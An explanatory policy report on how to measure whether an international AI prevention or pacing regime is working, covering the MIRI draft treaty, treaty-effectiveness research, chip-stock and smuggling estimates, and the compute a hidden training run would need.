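# Indicators for judging whether AI prevention regimes work over several years

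## What an AI prevention regime is and what it would mean for it to work

An AI prevention regime is a set of laws, licences, inspections and international agreements meant to stop or delay the development of AI systems that governments judge too dangerous. Most proposals focus on artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Their main fear is that people would lose control of such a system, which could lead to human extinction. Judging whether a regime is working some years after it begins requires indicators, which are measurable signs of something nobody can measure directly.

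The proposals all use a few technical terms. Companies make a modern AI model by training it, which means running data through chips that adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher agreement estimates that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work.) AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. They differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second.

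A licence is a permit that a company must hold before it trains a model or operates a large stock of chips. The authority can refuse or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter it, and no regulator can recall it. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the companies and computing power that produce them.

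### A worked example: the MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set out their regime in fifteen treaty articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update the technical limits.

The limits on training depend on how much compute a run uses. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report their code, data and expected FLOP, get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and accept monitoring by the Technical Body, which can pause the run. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text published alongside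 the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so the 10^23 limit would cover work on open-weight models already in circulation. Developers have already exceeded the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and people could keep using both.

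Owners would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be poorly suited to breaking the ban. The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so its owner could easily evade the reporting requirement. The earlier draft calls its thresholds best guesses that need further study.

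The agreement covers research as well as chips, because better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same computing power. It restricts research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and states could check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Medical, scientific and other narrow applications stay legal. If a state or company tries to build superintelligence anyway, members could escalate from sanctions to targeted cyber or military action.

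The halt has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of success, experts agree the methods would work on superintelligence, and controls on misuse are strong. They expect this could take decades.

### Halting and pacing

During 2026 the debate inside the AI industry settled on a milder idea, pacing. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that those tools did not yet exist. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, took up the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As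 he described it, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

What this would involve in practice is less settled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. They offer several ways to do it:

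- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of a company's computing power for serving customers (say 70%) and for safety work done in the open (say 25%);
- a rule that companies may use only models that are at least, say, nine months old to automate AI research;
- a legal ceiling on the risk that a company may create, with independent assessors to judge it.

They regard everything on that list except the risk ceiling as an imperfect proxy for lower risk, which is the real aim. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the second option with a company that cuts the share of its computing power spent on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the approaches into limits on inputs, safety tests that a developer must pass before going further, and speed limits on progress itself. He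 supports the general idea but complains that "no one knows what that means".

Some plans fall in between. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A halt and a pacing regime have to be measured differently. Under a halt, one confirmed training run above 10^24 FLOP is a breach, regardless of other results. Larger runs and better models are expected under pacing, so an evaluator can find fault only by comparing the speed of progress with an agreed speed, and no such speed has been set yet.

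### What exists in December 2026

No full prevention regime exists, and Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for one is missing. The existing rules are partial and mostly American. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and in 2026 it applied export controls to models too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply, and that OpenAI had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and limit who could use which version because officials had found similar capabilities in it. Several US states require developers to describe their safety practices publicly. Anthropic supported those laws but argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part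 2*, welcomes it as a step towards outside evaluators in every company. None of these measures caps the size of a training run. Evidence about how a full regime would perform therefore has to come from proposals, these partial measures and older treaties on other subjects.

### Outputs, outcomes and impact

Researchers have argued for decades about what it means for an environmental agreement to be effective. Some count an agreement as effective only if it solves the problem that prompted it, while others look at the whole chain from rules to results, according to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of this research. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* sets out a common division into three levels. Outputs are what the institution produces, such as regulations, certificates, reports and meetings.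 Outcomes are changes in the behaviour of the people it addresses. Impact is change in the problem. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness* applies all three to the ozone and climate regimes, so that a judgement at one level can be checked against the others.

The outputs of an AI prevention regime are its laws, licences and inspectors. Its outcomes are what developers and states do differently, such as registering chips or cancelling a training run. Its impact is that nobody builds the dangerous system. The candidate indicators differ in which of these three they measure.

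| Indicator | What an evaluator would count | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Summit communiqués | Declarations and pledges by governments and companies | Output |
| Treaty coverage | Share of the world's frontier chips, chip production and AI development in states bound by the treaty | Output |
| Inspections | Visits carried out; violations found and refusals of access | Output for the visits, outcome for the findings |
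| Licensed computing power | Share of the relevant chips that owners hold and use under a permit with monitoring | Outcome |
| Open-weight limits | Capability of the strongest models that developers still publish | Outcome |
| Capability trends | Speed at which the best AI systems improve | Impact, by proxy |
| Public support | Share of people who back the regime, year after year | None of the three; a condition for keeping it in force |

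Governments can produce outputs, such as new requirements, that have little effect. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements. The others may have been implemented without a public record, but a count of requirements would have included all 45 either way. Published scorecards can have a similar limitation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which rates countries on 25 criteria, uses "effectiveness" to mean how well a country has designed and prepared its rules before any results are observed, so a country could score highly before any developer had changed its behavior.

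Outcome measures can mislead too. A state could register every chip it owns, giving it a licensed share of 100%, and still use some of them, under a false description, for a training run that the treaty bans.

### Rival ideas of success

Even with flawless data, people would disagree about whether a regime had worked, because they want different things from it. For someone who thines nobody should ever build superintelligence, a regime that ends after thirty quiet years has failed. Scher and colleagues want a delay until safety is shown. So did the signatories of an October 2025 statement, more than 50,000 people by the AI Safety Newsletter's count, who called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Public opinion would then both help keep the prohibition in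 place and be one of the conditions for lifting it. Supporters of pacing would be content with fast progress as long as safeguards keep up. If a company trained a model at 10^26 FLOP in 2030 with evaluators on site and good safety results, Amodei could call that a success, but the MIRI draft would prohibit it because the training run would use a hundred times its compute limit.

Critics of a halt point to drawbacks that none of the indicators in the table measures. Amodei considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because of what the technology could do for medicine. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead, burden industry and create some openings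 for authoritarian abuse, since it centralises AI infrastructure and keeps track of researchers. They respond to the concern about abuse by arguing that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and whoever owns it can control it, but much weaker if superintelligence is far off, because the surveillance would begin at once.

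Pacing AI development also raises a concern about power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company whose chief executive proposes to slow the race is currently winning it. Slowing frontier development might improve safety but also keep today's leaders in place, and an evaluator who tracked only safety would miss the second effect.

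### Why prevention is hard to measure

A prevention regime changes what people can observe. Companies now announce their strongest models because the publicity helps them sell. Once training above a threshold is a crime, anyone who does it will keep quiet, so public lists will show fewer large models whether or not the training has stopped. Some of what officials know would also be secret, because under the MIRI draft the Technical Body tests new models but by default keeps the details to itself. Inspectors, however, would see things that nobody outside a company sees now, and the present baseline for comparison is poor. The evaluator METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If inspectors report forty violations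 in their first year, cheating may have risen, or it may have been there all along.

AI technology also changes while a regime is being evaluated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. The logarithm of that measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An evaluator who had projected the trend in 2025 would have had an outdated baseline within months. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a regime that relied on pretraining loss alone would miss any gains from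 that stage. Fixed limits on computing power also become outdated. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years, and at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given capability falls 27-fold in that time, though the Technical Body could tighten the thresholds sooner.

The main difficulty in judging a prevention regime is that it succeeds when something doesn't happen. *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. If that is right, and a treaty entered into force in 2027, there would be no superintelligence at the end of 2029 whether the treaty was working perfectly or everyone was ignoring it. There would also be none if superintelligence was much harder to build than its makers believed, or if a hidden project was a few months from finishing. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to estimate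 what developers and states would have done without the treaty.

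## Measuring a treaty's effect against what would have happened without it

Since at least the early 1990s, political scientists have tried to estimate what would have happened without a treaty, mostly for pollution agreements. Their evidence all comes from older treaties, but anyone evaluating an AI treaty would have to make the same calculations and would risk most of the same mistakes.

### The Oslo-Potsdam score

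The most explicit method is the Oslo-Potsdam score, which takes its name from the cities where its inventors worked. Helm and Sprinz (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, built it from the result under the regime, the result that would have come about with no regime, and the best result that the countries could have achieved together:

score = (actual result − no-regime result) ÷ (best possible result − no-regime result)

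The formula divides the improvement the regime delivered by the improvement that was possible. A regime that changed nothing scores 0, and one that achieved everything possible scores 1. Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to two treaties against air pollution that crosses European borders and found positive effects.

Suppose that under an AI treaty the frontier advances 40 units in five years on some index of capability. The treaty was meant to stop progress, so the best possible result is zero. If the frontier would have advanced 100 units without the treaty, the score is (40 − 100) ÷ (0 − 100), or 0.6. If investment in AI slumped for unrelated reasons, and the frontier would have advanced only 50 units without the treaty, the score is (40 − 50) ÷ (0 − 50), or 0.2. The inspections, licences and cancelled training runs are the same in both cases, and the result changes from fairly good to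 poor only because of the figure for progress without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

The choice of best result matters too. A supporter of pacing might put it at 30 units.

| Advance without the treaty | Score if the best result is 0 | Score if the best result is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

Weak regimes are the hardest to score because their scores are the most sensitive to the no-regime estimate. If the best result is zero, raising that estimate from 100 to 110 adds less than 0.04 to the score, while raising it from 50 to 60 adds 0.13. If the no-regime figure were below 40, the score would be negative, meaning that the treaty had sped AI up, for instance by setting off a secret race.

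Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental regimes, raised several objections to the method, which Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal answered in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*. Helm and Sprinz had defined the no-regime result as a Nash equilibrium, in which no country could do better by changing only its own policy. Young pointed out that there can be several such equilibria, and that population, economic growth and technology also affect the result. Hovi and colleagues granted both points but replied that no rival theory includes every relevant factor either. Young also worried that a regime could score highly while its side effects left the world worse off. This objection matters for AI because critics see drawbacks in a halt. Hovi and colleagues answered that they had deliberately kept the measure simple, and that evaluators can apply the same formula to other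 standards.

### Estimating the no-regime result

Researchers have mostly estimated what would have happened without a treaty by sending experts a coding manual, asking them to imagine that the treaty had never existed, and averaging their answers. Hovi and colleagues suggest using the full spread of estimates instead. If a panel's estimates for an AI treaty ran from 50 to 150 units, the score in the example would run from 0.2 to 0.73, and an average would hide how little the panel knew.

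Another method is to estimate what would have happened without the treaty using a statistical model. Researchers fit the model to everything that explains the results, including the treaty, then set the variables representing the treaty to zero. This works best with many countries and many years of data, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, most of them in the United States and China. Researchers can also simulate what each government would have decided on its own, or calculate how far each would have restrained itself if it had considered only the damage at home. For AI, that calculation requires an estimate of the damage from losing control of a superintelligence, and no agreed estimate exists.

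The easiest method is to compare the years before a treaty with the years after. Hovi and colleagues regret that this method appeals to social scientists and the media, because it ignores everything else that changed in the meantime. If an AI treaty had taken effect just before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, this method would have shown AI progress speeding up under the treaty.

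Hovi and colleagues argue that an evaluator who misjudges the no-regime result by about the same amount every year can still see whether a regime is getting better or worse. But the error has to stay steady, and in AI it might not. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the frontier would have advanced 20 units a year without the treaty, and it actually advances 8, for a yearly score of 0.6. In the third year investment slumps, which halves both the true no-regime pace and the actual one. The evaluator, still assuming 20, sees an advance of 4 and reports that the score has risen to 0.8, although the treaty is no more effective than before. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argues more generally that the score does not handle time adequately.

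### States join treaties they already meant to obey

Checking whether members keep their promises is simpler than estimating what would have happened without the treaty, but it can't replace that estimate, because governments choose which promises to make and may choose easy ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds about the same number and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

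Downs and colleagues argue that most treaties require little of states. They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly obey treaties without much enforcement and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They define a treaty's depth of cooperation as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly existing numbers, and SALT II left room for 50–70% more nuclear weapons. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some later arms treaties made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, but they doubt these are fair tests, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was collapsing.

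An AI treaty with some violations may be achieving more than one with none. A treaty that capped AI training runs at 10^30 FLOP would have perfect compliance for years because nobody is close to that size, whereas the MIRI draft would ban runs of a size that developers have already completed. States are also more tempted to cheat when a treaty requires them to change more. In a simple model of two countries with 100% tariffs, Downs and colleagues find that two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but that even permanent retaliation cannot protect cuts above about 37%.

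*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) tested for selection using data on up to 133 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 1967 to 1997. States promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions when they accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for other states, which makes the promise appear very effective. An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the groups and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to restrict payments.

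Von Stein found that among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. Once she controlled for other measurable factors, states in those four years behaved no differently from states that had already signed. The IMF contributed to this pattern by encouraging countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein then used a statistical method that allows for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

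Simmons and Hopkins disputed von Stein's conclusion in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accept that selection is a real problem, but argue that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them, so evidence of selection does not rule out an effect. They also object that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes are distributed. Their first argument is hard to dispute logically. A government may sign because it already wants to restrain its AI companies, and the treaty may then stop its successor from changing course.

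An evaluator could repeat von Stein's check by plotting each state's largest training runs in the years before and after it joined. But developers who saw a ban coming might hurry to finish large runs, and the drop afterwards would exaggerate the treaty's effect. States with no frontier developers could join without giving anything up, so a count of members means little unless the evaluator weights them by capacity.

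### What the statistical studies have found

The broadest study of whether treaties achieve their aims appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Steven Hoffman, who led it, says in his account for Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. To pool outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team divided each estimated effect by its standard error, which gives a Z-statistic.

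Only treaties on trade and finance showed consistent success. Those on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues showed no significant effect in the intended direction. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work if it relied on reporting and inspections without penalties.

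These results warrant caution. A Z-statistic shows how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. Poirier and Hoffman allow that many of the treaties may have "been insufficiently studied with rigorous methods", so failure to find an effect does not establish that a treaty failed. Pooling studies also does not remove their selection problem, and the success of finance treaties looks less secure given that von Stein's example was a finance treaty. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, raise a related doubt that the improvements newer studies credit to human rights treaties may simply reflect long-term trends.

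Hoffman's team also found larger effects in evaluations made at the time of signing than in those made at later legal stages. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. But Von Stein's data suggest that, at least for the IMF, restrictions were least common in the year states signed because the IMF generally did not let them join with restrictions in place. Restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years later.

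The closest precedent for an AI treaty is probably the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) counted 13 earlier statistical studies of its effect. Six linked membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In their own study, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked similarly likely to join. The estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

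*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Few countries have built a bomb, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a result. A more serious problem is that states that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it, so a country that never wanted them can look identical in the data to one that gave them up under pressure. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such hidden differences in motive would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

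Reasonable verdicts on the same treaty can differ widely, as the count of nuclear states shows. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* cites President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. Five had tested one by the time the treaty took effect in 1970, so five serves here as the best possible result. The Oslo-Potsdam score is 0.8 if the no-treaty figure is Kennedy's 25, and 0.6 if it is his 15. A sceptic who thinks the treaty's members never wanted the bomb would put the no-treaty figure at nine, which makes the score zero.

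### What quiet years prove

Suppose an AI treaty has been in force for *n* years and no catastrophe has happened. If the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk |
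|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |

The bound shows how little the quiet years can rule out on their own, though the actual risk could be far lower. After five quiet years, a yearly risk of 40% would still be compatible with the record, and few people would call a regime with that risk a success. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 quiet years.

Comparing two specific possibilities gives a similar answer. Suppose the yearly risk would be 1% under a working treaty and 10% under a useless one, and an evaluator initially thinks the two are equally likely. Five quiet years have a 95% chance under the working treaty and a 59% chance under the useless one. The evaluator's confidence that the treaty works should therefore rise from 50% to about 62% after five quiet years, and to about 72% after ten.

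Even these figures are generous, because they assume a constant risk. Under a limit on AI development, unused chips could accumulate and algorithms could improve, so the danger could grow. If the risk were 1% in the first year and doubled every year, the chance of five quiet years would still be 72%, but the risk in the sixth year would be 32%. Any years in which superintelligence was out of reach anyway would provide no evidence of whether the treaty worked.

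Evaluators therefore need intermediate indicators, which measure steps on the way to a catastrophe. These steps happen far more often than catastrophes, so evidence builds up faster. A regime might register thousands of chips and review dozens of training runs in a year. Clean inspections are also evidence of compliance if the inspectors would probably have caught a violation. Each indicator still needs a counterfactual, but a narrower one. For example, an investigator can read a company's budgets and chip orders from before the treaty to find out whether it would have cancelled a training run anyway.

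Intermediate indicators can also give warning while there is time to act. In 1990 Iraq was a member of the NPT and had never tested a nuclear weapon, so a count of nuclear states would have shown no change. After the 1991 Gulf War, according to CSIS, coalition forces found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that is enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test.

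## Computing power under licence, and what it is used for

Regulators can count chips more easily than algorithms or skilled researchers, so proposals for a prevention regime usually begin with computing power. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The simplest indicator built on a count of chips is the licensed share:

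licensed share = H100-equivalents under licence and monitoring ÷ all H100-equivalents in existence

This indicator is the share of the world's AI computing power that is held under licence. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and 15 million of them were under licence, the share would be 75%. A regulator could get the licensed total from its own register, but it would have to estimate the world total, because people who hide chips don't report them. The evidence on this indicator comes from proposals, public estimates of chip supply, and American export controls, which show how chips get past restrictions.

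### Estimating the world's stock of chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its *AI Chip Sales* starts from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. For Nvidia, the largest maker, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, then uses prices to work out how many of each the company shipped (*Methodology*). It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3.

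Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* adds chips from AMD, Google and Amazon and estimates a total of about 20 million.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, it would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to roughly 50 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, about a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

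This growth can make a licensing scheme look better than it is. Suppose a government licenses only new chips. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the licensed share would reach 62% after one year and 85% after two, even though all 20 million original chips would still be outside the scheme.

An authority can check the sales figures against other data. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so an authority with access to its records could count most chips before anyone could hide them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the main chip designers use. If a designer bought enough memory for a million chips but reported selling 800,000, it would have to explain the difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that uses customs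 records to estimate where chips end up.

Electricity use offers another check. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, by working out which Nvidia models OpenAI had probably added each year and how much power each draws in a server. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, however, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about a third. OpenAI is an easy case because it publishes its power capacity, but Epoch AI still can't be sure whether the figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, including the cooling.

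Satellite images and building permits help analysts find large data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its register of 86 sites covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, leaving more than half outside the register.

A regime could replace much of this guesswork with mandatory reports. Makers would report each chip they sold by serial number, and owners would report where they installed it and when they scrapped it. The figure for licensed computing power would then be only as accurate as these reports. Epoch AI describes a case in which the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Had Megaspeed registered every import, a regulator relying on the paperwork would have recorded a licensed share of 100% for the company, instead of the 63% that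 a count of the machines would have given.

Monitoring built into the chips could supply some of the missing data. An authority's server would send a chip a message, and the chip would return a reply signed with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip could also keep a tamper-resistant record of how heavily its owner used it. The authority could then publish the share of registered chips that still reply. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or stolen, and the figure wouldn't show which. If 98% of a million registered chips replied, 20,000 would be unaccounted for. Owners would also have physical access to the chips for years and could tamper with them, and older chips without the feature would need some other check.

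### Where the count goes wrong

Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents introduces error. The unit compares chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy. Actual performance also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw capacity grew 2.6-fold. An authority that counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of that increase.

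Sales also differ from the number of chips in use. Epoch AI tries to count chips once suppliers have delivered them, and those chips may wait months for a building and a power supply. Its count does not subtract retired chips, which makes little difference while the stock is growing this fast. Under a treaty that stopped most chip production, retirement would matter much more. Epoch AI puts a chip's lifespan at three to six years. If the stock were stable and chips lasted five years, owners would scrap about a fifth of them each year, and an owner who wanted a hidden cluster could report working chips as scrap. A regulator would need proof of destruction before it removed a chip from the register.

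Someone studying the industry can tolerate most of these errors. Epoch AI's 90% intervals typically span a factor of about two. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips, and it omits some smaller makers.

Ownership of computing power is concentrated, which would help a new regime at the start. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of tracked compute at the end of 2025, so a government could license a fairly high share by dealing with five companies. The remaining 29% would be almost 6 million H100-equivalents, and finding the last few thousand of these could take much longer than licensing the 14 million that the five companies own.

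### How many chips smugglers move

The United States has prohibited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These controls provide the best available evidence on how many chips escape a legal restriction. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

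Epoch AI reached this figure by two routes. It first collected indictments and press investigations about chips that had gone missing from legitimate supply chains. These cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, the missing chips at Megaspeed and a US indictment accusing employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Most of the allegations remain unproven. Epoch AI discounted the total for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

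The second method starts from the black market inside China. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume of each, then allowed for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000.

Epoch AI is most uncertain about the share of chip smuggling that investigators detect. It assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers rates as low as 10% plausible. No one has measured the rate for chips.

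Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst began with the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model.

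Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An AI authority could repeat this comparison every quarter at little cost.

Smuggling might be lower under a treaty than under export controls. Selling export-controlled chips inside China is legal, and the sellers advertise. If China joined the treaty, its own police would be looking for those sellers. But stricter rules can also make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the United States had tightened its controls. A rise in smuggling may therefore mean that a rule has begun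 to deny people chips they want, although the extra smuggled chips are still dangerous.

### What 950 chips can do

How much leakage a regime can tolerate depends on what it prohibits. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In a real training run an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40% of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers, it delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. A month has about 2.63 million seconds, so the number of chips needed to reach the limit in a month is

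10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 2.63 × 10^6) ≈ 950

Someone willing to wait a year would need only about 80 chips. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers, as major AI companies now often do, could use roughly half as many in either case.

The figure of 950 is tiny compared with the world stock. The table assumes that every chip outside the licensing scheme is used for the same training run.

| Licensed share | Chips outside, stock of 20 million | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chips outside, stock of 50 million | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
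|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 500,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 35 hours | 50,000 | 14 hours |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 14 days | 5,000 | 6 days |
| 99.999% | 200 | 145 days | 500 | 58 days |

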